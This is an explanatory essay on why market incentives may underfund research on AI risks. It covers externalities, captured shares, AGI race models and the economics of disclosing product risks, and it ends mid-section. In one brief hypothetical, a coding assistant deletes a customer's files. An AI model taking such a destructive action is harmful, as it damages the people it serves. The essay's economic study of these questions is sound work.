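# Why private incentives underfund research on AI risks, and what research spending shows

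## What is research on AI risks, and who pays for it?

Research on AI risks, or risk research for short, studies what harm artificial intelligence may cause or how to prevent it. For example, engineers at AI companies test whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, and physicians in hospitals check whether doctors lose skill after months of working with AI. Companies, universities, governments and charities each pay for part of this research, and many economists and AI researchers suspect that together they pay for too little.

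The suspicion that private incentives underfund research on AI risks rests on an old idea in economics. A business that pays the whole cost of research but receives only part of its value will do less of it than is good for society. Applying this idea to AI takes some care, because people define risk research differently and compare it with different things.

### What counts as risk research

Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. One recent example is inference-time scaling, in which a developer (a company that builds general-purpose AI models) lets a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Their report,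 written for governments with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, surveys the evidence on general-purpose AI.

Safety research is the part of risk research that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the data a model learns from can keep the model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Any definition of safety research would include that work, but definitions differ on how much else to include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes the field as technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and includes research on hardening society against misuse, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams,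 2024) counted only research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks, which would exclude DNA screening.

Estimates of how much risk research exists also depend on which conferences are counted. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Three of these are devoted to ethics and society, and they supplied only 2.5 percent of the papers. But they are the main venues for research on fairness and auditing, so a count that skips them probably misses more risk research than that percentage suggests.

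Other studies leave the technology as it is and measure what happens when people use it. A benefit study measures a gain, such as higher productivity or better diagnosis. A harm study measures a loss or a danger, so it belongs to risk research, though often not to safety research. Both kinds of study have been done on colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. Software can now flag suspicious spots on the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a benefit study, a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the software raised the adenoma detection rate, the usual measure of a colonoscopy's quality, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The harm study compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after doctors had begun using AI routinely. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval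 for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

The benefit result deserves more confidence than the loss of skill, because the benefit trial assigned patients to AI or no AI at random. The loss of skill comes from a before-and-after comparison, which can also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime. Sánchez therefore treats it as a signal that needs further testing, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy as reassuring. However, the benefit trial did not measure whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

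### A borderline case

Some research makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The best-known case is training on human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked answers the model had produced. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

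On a test of truthfulness, the adjusted model gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as before. It also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, though it did not improve significantly on tests of bias. These results look like safety research, but raters also preferred the full-size adjusted model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a small version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the numbers set during training). Getting better answers from a much smaller model is close to a textbook case of "the same for less".

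Delaney and colleagues note that training on human ratings began as a safety technique, and they conclude that no clear boundary separates safety research from capability research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes measuring how a method affects both a safety goal and general capabilities, and counting it as safety research only if it improves the balance between them. Training on human ratings might well pass this test. It made models more truthful, while their scores on standard language tests fell on some tasks at first and held roughly steady once the researchers had refined the procedure. But the test does not measure whether customers like the product better, which determines whether a company would have paid for the work anyway.

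### Why a market might buy too little

A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be kept from using. Many things have only one of these properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of ocean fishing and satellite networks. Anyone can fish the open ocean, but every catch leaves fewer fish. A satellite network can serve one more user at no loss to the rest, but its owner can lock people out.

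The same is true of a good test of AI systems once its makers publish it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) discusses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that show what a model can do. One research group's use of a benchmark doesn't limit another's. Regulators and companies deciding which model to buy rely on the results without having to pay for the benchmark. These benefits depend largely on publication, because a test kept inside one company remains its private property, however useful it might be to others.

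The value that reaches these outsiders is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. The captured share is the fraction of the total value that the sponsor receives (economists call this appropriability). Suppose a benchmark costs $2 million to build and is worth $10 million to everyone who will ever use it. It is worth building for society as a whole, but a company with a captured share of one tenth would get back only $1 million and would sensibly decline. When many projects fail for this reason, the result is under-supply, which means that less of something is produced than would be if all its costs and benefits to society were counted.

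Firms differ in how much of the value of their safety spending they capture. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it is not paid for the full value its investment creates. Competition generally leads the downstream businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the industry as a whole. Tsoy models safety spending in general, but the mechanism also applies to research, which is one part of that spending.

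Free riding, using what others paid for without contributing to it, makes matters worse. Blomquist and colleagues describe how each company or country may hold back because it expects to benefit from safety that others pay for. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is more hopeful, arguing that certain safety findings give so little competitive advantage that rivals can share them, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. But such findings may also earn a company nothing, which gives it little reason to fund the research.

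Bengio and colleagues argue that the market fails partly because many of the harms that AI may cause fall on third parties. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the price of the system doesn't reflect the harm to the victim. When such harms are also diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, companies have less reason to prevent them, and may spend less on research and other precautions than would be best for society. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The law may not solve these problems, because responsibility is spread across developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users.

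The repeated "may" in that summary is warranted. The summary also relies more on externalities from harm than on knowledge being a public good. If courts made every developer pay in full for the damage its products did, the externalities would shrink a great deal, but rivals could still use published findings for free. Judging how strong each problem is, and whether it hinders risk research more than other research, requires the full economic argument.

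### Too little, or too little by comparison

People who worry that there is too little risk research often conflate two claims. The absolute claim is that society would gain from more risk research. The relative claim is that society has too little risk research compared with capability research or benefit studies. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that "we should strongly suspect" an under-supply of exploratory safety research, because basic research has high upfront costs and produces ideas that spill over to others. It therefore considers public grants essential. This argument is about the total amount of safety research, and it tells us little about the balance between safety and capability research. The paper also notes that all AI research produces mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms, and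 ideas about making models more capable leak to competitors too. Capability research could therefore be under-supplied for the same reason.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and calls for public and private money so that safety research can keep pace. This gap alone does not establish a shortage. Households spend far less on smoke alarms than on furniture, but that does not mean they own too few smoke alarms. The ratio matters if the need for safety research grows as models improve, and in some areas it clearly does. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, for instance, points out that more capable models require harder test questions, while the sponsor still receives only a fraction of the social value.

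Hospitals, buyers and legislators learn about AI's effects from published studies. If researchers look for benefits much more often than harms, these readers could form too favorable a view of AI, even if there is plenty of research overall.

### Who pays, and what they want

Developers pay for research that helps them build and sell models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentator's close reading of the document that the developer Anthropic wrote to describe its business to investors. Mowshowitz interprets the core plan as using AI to improve AI, which the company claims it must do or lose to rivals. Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial motives for safety research: it protects a company's reputation with customers and recruits, it helps the company comply with regulation, and some of it makes the product more useful. They left the personal values of founders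 and staff out of their analysis. All three companies they studied began with reducing large-scale AI risks as an important aim, but Delaney and colleagues doubted how far such aims would influence research choices as the financial stakes grew.

Universities contribute mainly salaries and researchers' time, and some of that money comes from government or foundation grants. Their researchers want findings they can publish. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, suits them because it yields papers and does not require the largest models. Cost also limits what they can study. Bengio and colleagues note that independent researchers often lack the computing power to study training methods as effectively as companies can.

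Governments want both safety and growth. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a discussion in which Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, said that markets reward speed and scale, while governments must manage risk without stifling progress. Many governments also regard AI as economically and strategically important. The same government may therefore fund both capability research and risk research, and may hesitate to take precautions that it thinks other countries will skip.

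Philanthropic funders, who give money without expecting a profit, mostly look for work that other funders have left undone. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, describes filling "the most important gaps" and betting on neglected topics in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting staff for the same organisation, argues that very little of the commercial, government and nonprofit infrastructure the world needs for AI exists yet. A funder with this aim has to watch the others closely because, as Delaney and colleagues warn, it may otherwise waste money duplicating research that companies would have done anyway.

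### Papers, money and compute

The amount of risk research is usually expressed as a safety share, meaning safety research as a percentage of a stated total of papers, money or compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models). The share can be quite different depending on which of the three is counted.

Papers are public and easy to count, but companies keep some of their research to themselves. According to Delaney and colleagues, they may do so because a finding could help a competitor or a foreign government, or because nobody wants to write it up. Counting papers therefore overstates universities' share of the research. It also gives a paper that took a month of work the same weight as one that took five years.

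Spending figures can cover unpublished work if the funder discloses it, but they can easily count the same money twice. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of the main philanthropic funders, cautions that some grants may appear in two rows because one funder gives through another. Figures that include pledges also count money that has not yet paid for research. According to the recruiting post, much philanthropic capital is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can find and vet projects.

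A chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer at the same time, so the compute used for safety research shows what a developer gives up to do it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines how to divide compute among customers, capability research and safety research. It compares taking the compute for safety from customers alone with cutting capability research as well. Safety's share of total compute would rise by the same amount either way, but capability research would continue at full speed if only customers lost compute.

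Measuring research by compute also misses whole kinds of work. The study of doctors' skills in colonoscopy needed clinics, patient records and statisticians, but hardly any compute. It appeared in a medical journal, so a count of papers at AI conferences would miss it too.

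## Why would private firms fund less risk research than benefit research?

Around 1960, two economists explained why businesses spend too little on research. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), pointed out that the results of basic research are often useful in industries where the company that funded it does no business. Patents help only a little, since nobody can patent a law of nature. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), argued that information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Research is also risky, so cautious companies avoid it. Arrow concluded that a free market would underfund research, and that the shortfall would be worst for the most basic kinds.

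This theory supports the absolute claim but not the relative one, because it applies just as well to capability research and to benefit studies.

### Innovators keep little of what they create

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that American companies outside farming have captured about 2.2 percent of the value of the new technology they introduced since the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his working paper, reports the estimate.

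That figure is based on two other estimates. Innovators captured about 7 percent of the gains in the first year, and their extra profits then shrank by about 20 percent a year as patents expired and competitors copied the idea or found a way around it. At those rates, an invention that saved the economy $100 million a year would earn its maker about $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the eleventh, while the economy would still save $100 million a year. Nordhaus (2005) revised the study in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* and again concluded that producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the gains and that most had gone to consumers.

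The 2.2 percent is an average over half a century and many industries, so it is a poor guide to any one AI company. But computing companies probably keep no more than the average. Nordhaus calculated that if innovators kept 90 percent of the gains from new technology, the value of computer, software and telecommunications companies would have risen by about $6 trillion in the late 1990s, which is close to what happened on the stock market. At the rates he estimated, the rise would have been only $400 billion. Some evidence from NBER suggests that innovators in these industries kept even less than others, because imitators followed quickly and information is cheap to copy.

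So society is probably short of benefit research too. To show that risk research is even more underfunded, one has to show that sponsors keep even less of its value. Nordhaus's work suggests where such a difference could come from. Drug companies have well-defined products and strong patents, and may keep a large fraction of what their research is worth. In weather forecasting, the knowledge is public, and hardly anyone can profit from improving it. A warning that some kind of AI system fails in dangerous ways is more like a storm forecast than a drug, because it does the most good when everybody hears it, and by then it is too late to charge for it.

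### When a company pays for a study

A company that cares only about profit will fund a study if αV > C, where V is the study's value to society, α is the share of that value the company captures, and C is the study's cost. Society as a whole gains whenever V > C. The following example uses invented numbers to compare two studies with the same cost and the same value to society.

| | Benefit study | Risk study |
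|---|---|---|
| Value to society | 40 | 40 |
| Change in the sponsor's sales | +20 | −6 |
| Accident costs the sponsor avoids | 0 | 4 |
| Sponsor's gain before the cost of the study | 20 | −2 |
| Captured share | 50% | −5% |
| Cost of the study | 10 | 10 |
| Sponsor's final gain or loss | +10 | −12 |

Society would gain 30 from either study, but the company funds only the benefit study. It would turn down the risk study even if someone else paid the whole bill, because it would still end up 2 worse off. Here the example departs from Nelson and Arrow. In their theory the sponsor receives too small a part of the value, and a large enough subsidy solves the problem. If the risk study had no effect on sales, a grant of slightly more than 6 would be enough, since the company would save 4 in accidents and pay the remaining cost. The lost sales make the captured share negative, and then the company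 needs payment on top of its costs. (It could also avoid the lost sales by keeping the results to itself, a possibility that deserves separate treatment.)

Society loses little from the lost sales, because customers who learn of a danger and buy something safer are better off, and another company gets their money. Similarly, if most of the benefit study's 20 in new sales comes from customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good product from a rival, the sponsor gains far more than it creates. A company might even fund a benefit study that costs 10 and is worth only 5 to society, if it wins enough business from competitors. Spillovers therefore lead companies to do too little benefit research, while the chance to take customers from rivals leads them to do too much.

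Companies also decide how much to spend on a whole line of research, and they will spend too little if they capture only a small share of its value. *The Benchmark Ceiling* makes this argument formally for companies that make tests for AI models. Society benefits most if they keep improving a test until another dollar of spending adds only a dollar of value. A company that receives a tenth of the value will stop much earlier, when another dollar would still add ten dollars of value for society.

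A difference in captured shares can produce an even larger difference in spending. Suppose a company has to spend four times as much to double the value of its research, which is one simple way to represent diminishing returns. It would then spend a quarter of the amount that is best for society if it captured half of the value, and a hundredth if it captured a tenth. A fivefold difference in the captured share thus becomes a 25-fold difference in spending relative to the best amount. The exact multiple depends on the assumption about returns, but some amplification occurs whenever returns diminish gradually.

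The relative claim therefore holds if companies capture a smaller share of the value of risk research than of benefit research with similar cost and total value. One good reason to expect this is that, as Bengio and colleagues point out, many of AI's harms fall on third parties, and victims who never bought the product cannot reward the company for making it safer. Another is that people seldom notice an accident that did not happen, while customers notice when a product helps them finish a report in half the time. This is reasoning about incentives, not a measurement. Nordhaus estimated captured shares for industries and for the economy, but his figures do not separate research on a product's dangers from research on its uses.

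### When the condition fails

The argument is weakest where harm falls on the company's own customers and they can tell what caused it. If a coding assistant deletes a business's files, the business will notice, complain and perhaps switch to a competitor. The developer then captures much of the value of learning how to prevent such accidents, because customers will pay more for a product without them. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, similarly argue that companies competing to offer the best coding help may make their models easier to control as a by-product, even if none of them is thinking about safety.

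But paying customers protect people only from dangers that the customers can see and care about. A patient harmed by a hospital's software did not choose it, and a user who slowly loses a skill may never connect the loss with the product.

Liability can also raise the share of a study's value that the developer captures. In the example above, the developer would fund the risk study if it saved the developer more than 16 in accident costs, enough to cover the 10 for the study and the 6 in lost sales. If all 40 of the study's value consists of accidents prevented, the developer would have to bear more than 40 percent of the harm. Courts may be able to impose that much liability for an injury with an obvious cause, but they will find it much harder when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people.

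The funding gap can also close because some benefit studies are hard to profit from. A careful trial showing that AI tutors help children learn to read would be useful to schools, but it would also help sell competitors' tutors. No single company would keep much of the trial's value, so companies might neglect it as badly as a study of the risks. Companies have more reason to fund benefit research than risk research mainly when the research is about their own products. They may gladly pay for a study of the dangers of a competitor's product.

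Whether a firm funds a study depends on the study's cost as well as the share of the benefits the firm captures. A risk study that costs 1, saves the firm 4 in accidents and does not affect sales is worth funding out of self-interest alone. The condition predicts a shortage of expensive risk research whose benefits go to outsiders, but not a complete absence of risk research.

### Free riding and the cost of delay

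The example so far has involved only one company, and competition adds two problems. One is that developers can free ride on safety findings that rivals publish. Suppose a new way of preventing accidents costs 10 to discover and would save each of two developers 8. Together they would gain 6, but neither will pay for it alone. If it would save each of them 12, either would pay for it alone if necessary, but each would rather wait, because paying leaves it with a gain of 2, while letting the other pay gives it 12. The research may then come late or not at all, although both developers want it.

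A temporary lead in capability research can be worth more to a developer than one in risk research. Being first with a more capable model can win customers in the months before rivals catch up, but a better method for detecting hidden flaws may not attract any unless buyers can see the improvement and care about it. Free riding alone does not explain why firms would favor capability research, because rivals can copy both kinds.

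The other problem is that research meant to find dangers before release may delay the launch, whereas a company can study its product's benefits while customers are already paying for it. If the risk study in the example took a month and the delay cost the developer another 5 in sales, its loss would grow from 12 to 17. The developer could also lose its lead. Bryan and Teodoridis warn that when breakthroughs bring large rewards and the inventor does not pay for harm, companies will race to market regardless of the safety risk.

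### The race model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn

How much a company cuts its safety spending in a race depends on what it expects the others to do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

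Their main result is that splitting the industry among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous. Suppose five firms share the money and chips that two firms had before. Each firm now puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the risk of doom rises.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they keep racing to build AGI even though it has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, a firm can expect AGI to be worth building despite the danger. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

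In an invented example, a firm gains 100 if it wins the race to build AGI, and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. One firm working alone would run a 45 percent risk of doom, while two firms racing would run a 60 percent risk because both would cut corners. The single firm can expect to gain 10, which is a 55 percent chance of winning 100 minus a 45 percent chance of losing 100. With two firms racing, even the firm that builds AGI can expect to lose 20. But a firm that drops out cannot win and still faces the 45 percent risk from its rival, so it can expect to lose 45. If it stays in and wins half the time that the world survives, it can expect to lose only 40. Both firms therefore stay in, though both would be better off if neither built AGI.

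In such a race, firms can spend new resources on speed as well as safety, so more money for safety research does not necessarily help. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms use part of them for safety, while above it they raise the risk. Limiting access to computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

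A new competitor can lower the risk if it differs from the others. For example, a government project that put safety before speed could lead private firms to behave more cautiously. A commitment by an existing firm can also help. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, the others should slow down too, and all of them may gain. Bueno de Mesquita adds that this gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everybody reduce the pressure to keep up.

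Like Tsoy's model, this one covers all safety spending, and the alternative to that spending is speed. It therefore supports the claim that competition shifts spending from safety research to capability research, but it has little bearing on whether companies publish more studies of benefits than of harms.

### Do more rivals always mean more danger?

Other models reach the same general conclusion but differ on the reason and the exceptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing. The first is an externality, because a developer that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. The second, which Gan calls the contest, is that speeding up improves the developer's chance of commercial leadership. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating the programming side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every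 field. Three developers choose how much of their compute to devote to capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent.

In Gan's illustrative calculation, the three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research spending to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 4.1 percent. The 75 percent is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results reflect the model's assumptions at least as much as they reflect AI.

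A month of delay at racing speed would reduce the accumulated risk by 8.3 percent, in Gan's units. The developers discount the future at 0.25 percent a month, so a company that bore all of the danger and had no rivals would wait a month to reduce the risk by just 0.25 percent. If it bore one third of the danger, it would require a reduction of 0.75 percent. That is still far below 8.3 percent, so almost all of the remaining hurry must come from the wish to win.

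The externality still matters because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every advantage of speed, including the chance of winning. Removing the contest before the externality eliminates over 90 percent of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference. With a starting probability of 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent.

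Gan also asks what would happen if every developer had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research, five times as much as before. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, largely because Gan assumes that half of what developers normally learn about safety requires no dedicated compute and that the rest has strongly diminishing returns. Five times the compute therefore makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If those assumptions are roughly right, time is harder to replace than compute. The result is too pessimistic if a lack of chips is the main constraint on safety research.

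In Gan's model, adding developers makes each one race harder, as long as the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new developer adds its own danger, individual developers may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

In a dangerous race, spillovers are useful because they weaken the incentive to do capability research. Nelson and Arrow worried that this same effect would make research too scarce. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its own research added, since that research would advance everyone's models. They would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case rather than a description of open-source AI, because real publication is delayed and incomplete, and it also helps foreign competitors.

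The effects of competition are less clear when companies or their customers care about more than speed. In Tsoy's model, competition raises safety spending among the downstream businesses. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which companies care about morals as well as profit and can sell either a safer product or a slightly better but more harmful one. Stronger competition has two opposing effects in this model, and either may be larger. It makes the safer product harder to sell, but it also lowers everyone's profits, so a company sacrifices less by behaving well.

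Self-interest can even restrain a race if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily without their help. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

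Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half of racing speed. If both firms instead keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no risk of disaster. They are better off pacing if racing would expose them to a disaster risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year. Each firm may still be tempted to race alone, because it would gain from its own progress without suffering from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is stable when the danger is low and pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

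The firms in this model know how the danger grows as they move ahead of safety, but real developers need risk research to find out. A developer that pays for this research also informs its rivals, if they believe the findings, and their restraint may be the most valuable result. A captured share calculated from one company's sales and accidents would leave out this benefit.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

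In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached the surprising conclusion that a race is more dangerous when developers know how capable their competitors are. In their model, each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

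In a simple case, a leading team that knows it is 0.7 ahead in capability can choose a safety level of almost 0.7 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. The risk of disaster is then about 30 percent. If the leader knows it is only 0.1 ahead, it can choose a safety level of just under 0.1, and the risk is about 90 percent. Teams that do not know the size of the gap cannot adjust their precautions as precisely. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and greater hostility between them can raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

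However, the rule that the team slightly ahead always wins is extreme. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) examines races between states to build a dangerous military technology, in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The more a small lead matters, the more decisive the race. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. Unless the race is highly decisive, it is safer when all capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

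Whether this applies to AI companies depends on how much they gain from a small lead. If customers divide their business among several developers with similar models, a lead of a few months matters little, and openness should make the race safer. But if the first developer to automate AI research could leave the others behind for good, the race would be close to the case Armstrong and colleagues feared.

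In the same model, a race also becomes more dangerous the more its overall safety depends on the eventual loser, because of the same free-rider problem. The winner has a strong incentive to take precautions if they alone determine safety, but when a competitor's mistakes can also cause a disaster, each side's precautions protect the other, and each can leave part of the work to its rival.

The case for openness about whether firms have slowed down is stronger than the case for openness about how capable they are. Fudenberg and Koh find that an understanding to slow down is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product. A firm that secretly breaks the understanding then builds a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it gains more from cheating.

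Partial openness can discourage firms from stopping, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot resume development once they stop, and that are unsure whether their rival is rational or will carry on regardless. If a firm can see immediately that its rival has stopped, it can safely follow. If the news takes very long to arrive, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing. Between these extremes, faster news makes it more attractive for each firm to wait for the other to stop first, and when both wait, neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough.

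### Too little innovation, or the wrong kind?

In the race models, capability research can only go faster or slower. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is more concerned with its direction. As Bryan and Teodoridis summarise his argument, the most capable models are so expensive to build that smaller competitors will be kept out and a few large companies will decide how the technology develops. These companies will put too much effort into replacing workers, because they count wages as a cost and ignore what wages are worth to society. They will also pay too little attention to misinformation and other dangers to society and democracy, since these do not directly affect their profits.

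The last part of this argument applies the captured-share condition to society as a whole. The part about workers goes further, because it implies that even research with clear benefits may be the wrong kind of research. A benefit study showing that software can do an employee's job for less would count the employer's savings but might not count what happened to the employee.

Bryan and Teodoridis reply that policymakers must also consider that markets usually underfund innovation, because early inventors receive little of the profit from the later breakthroughs they make possible. A rule that discourages harmful research can therefore also discourage research that is already underfunded. Suppose an AI product brings society 100 in benefits and causes 20 in harm, while its developer keeps 15 of the benefits. If strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm, it loses 5 and abandons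 a product worth 80 to society. If it pays for none, it would also sell a product with 100 in harm and 20 in benefits, as long as it made a profit. Strict liability thus encourages risk research but may reduce the innovation that such research would study.

Punishing known harms can also push developers towards approaches that nobody has studied. Bryan and Teodoridis cite the economist Joshua Gans, who considers two ways of building AI. One has proven benefits and visible harms, while the other's benefits and harms are still uncertain. If regulators penalise only the harms they can see, companies may switch to the uncertain approach, which could be just as dangerous and less useful.

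The history of nuclear power gives this worry some support. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types that differed greatly in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for proven designs, and safety rules also favored those designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. Bryan and Teodoridis conclude that regulators should preserve experimentation and ban things in advance only when the harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

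The market still underfunds risk research. Bryan and Teodoridis list safety among the subjects that may be easier to encourage outside the private sector, along with basic advances that companies struggle to profit from. They do not expect universities to solve the problem alone, because academics also choose topics with journals and grants in mind.

Their disagreement with Acemoglu matters more for how much capability research there should be. If the benefits of capability research that spill over to society are larger than the harms that companies ignore, society needs more of both capability and risk research, and the right balance could still heavily favor capabilities. If the ignored harms and the race for leadership are larger, companies already do too much capability research, and funding more risk research would correct only part of the imbalance.

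## Why might a developer avoid looking for harm, or keep the findings private?

A company can lose customers if its study uncovers a danger, which is why the company in the earlier example would turn down the risk study even if somebody else paid for it. But a company can also do the study, use what it learns and tell nobody. Economists began to analyse this option closely in the 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products, and an influential early conclusion was that keeping quiet should not work.

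### Why silence should give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that a box without a label is empty.

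The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose safe, middling and dangerous AI models are equally common, and fully informed buyers would pay 90 for a safe one, 60 for a middling one and 30 for a dangerous one. If no developer publishes its test results, buyers pay the average, 60. Developers of safe models then have a reason to publish, since that gets them 90. Once they do, buyers know that any developer that hasn't published has a middling or dangerous model, so they pay it only 45. Developers of middling models then publish too, and get 60. Buyers now know that the remaining models are dangerous, and pay 30 for them. Buyers end up knowing how safe each model is, even without a law requiring disclosure.

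Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold but not falsify them. The buyer suspects that anything the salesman withholds is unfavorable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything that matters.

Buyers have to be able to check the claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world. "Our model is safe" is closer to the boast. Where buyers cannot check quality but can see when a product breaks down, a warranty can replace the claim, because buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full compensation. Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof in effect relies on the buyer being able to verify the statement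 "I have reported everything I know", which is a strong assumption.

Even sellers who never lie can leave buyers poorly informed. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A developer with 50 test results, whose readers will look at only five, would publish the best five. Readers could infer that none of the other 45 was better than the worst of those five, but not how much worse they were. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. Raising the standard for a pass could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

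### When silence works

Unraveling stops if buyers cannot tell whether a silent developer has bad results or no results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, and the paper became a standard starting point for models in which outsiders do not know what information a company has. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the idea to dangerous products. In their model, testing costs some firms more than others, so only some test, and buyers cannot see which.

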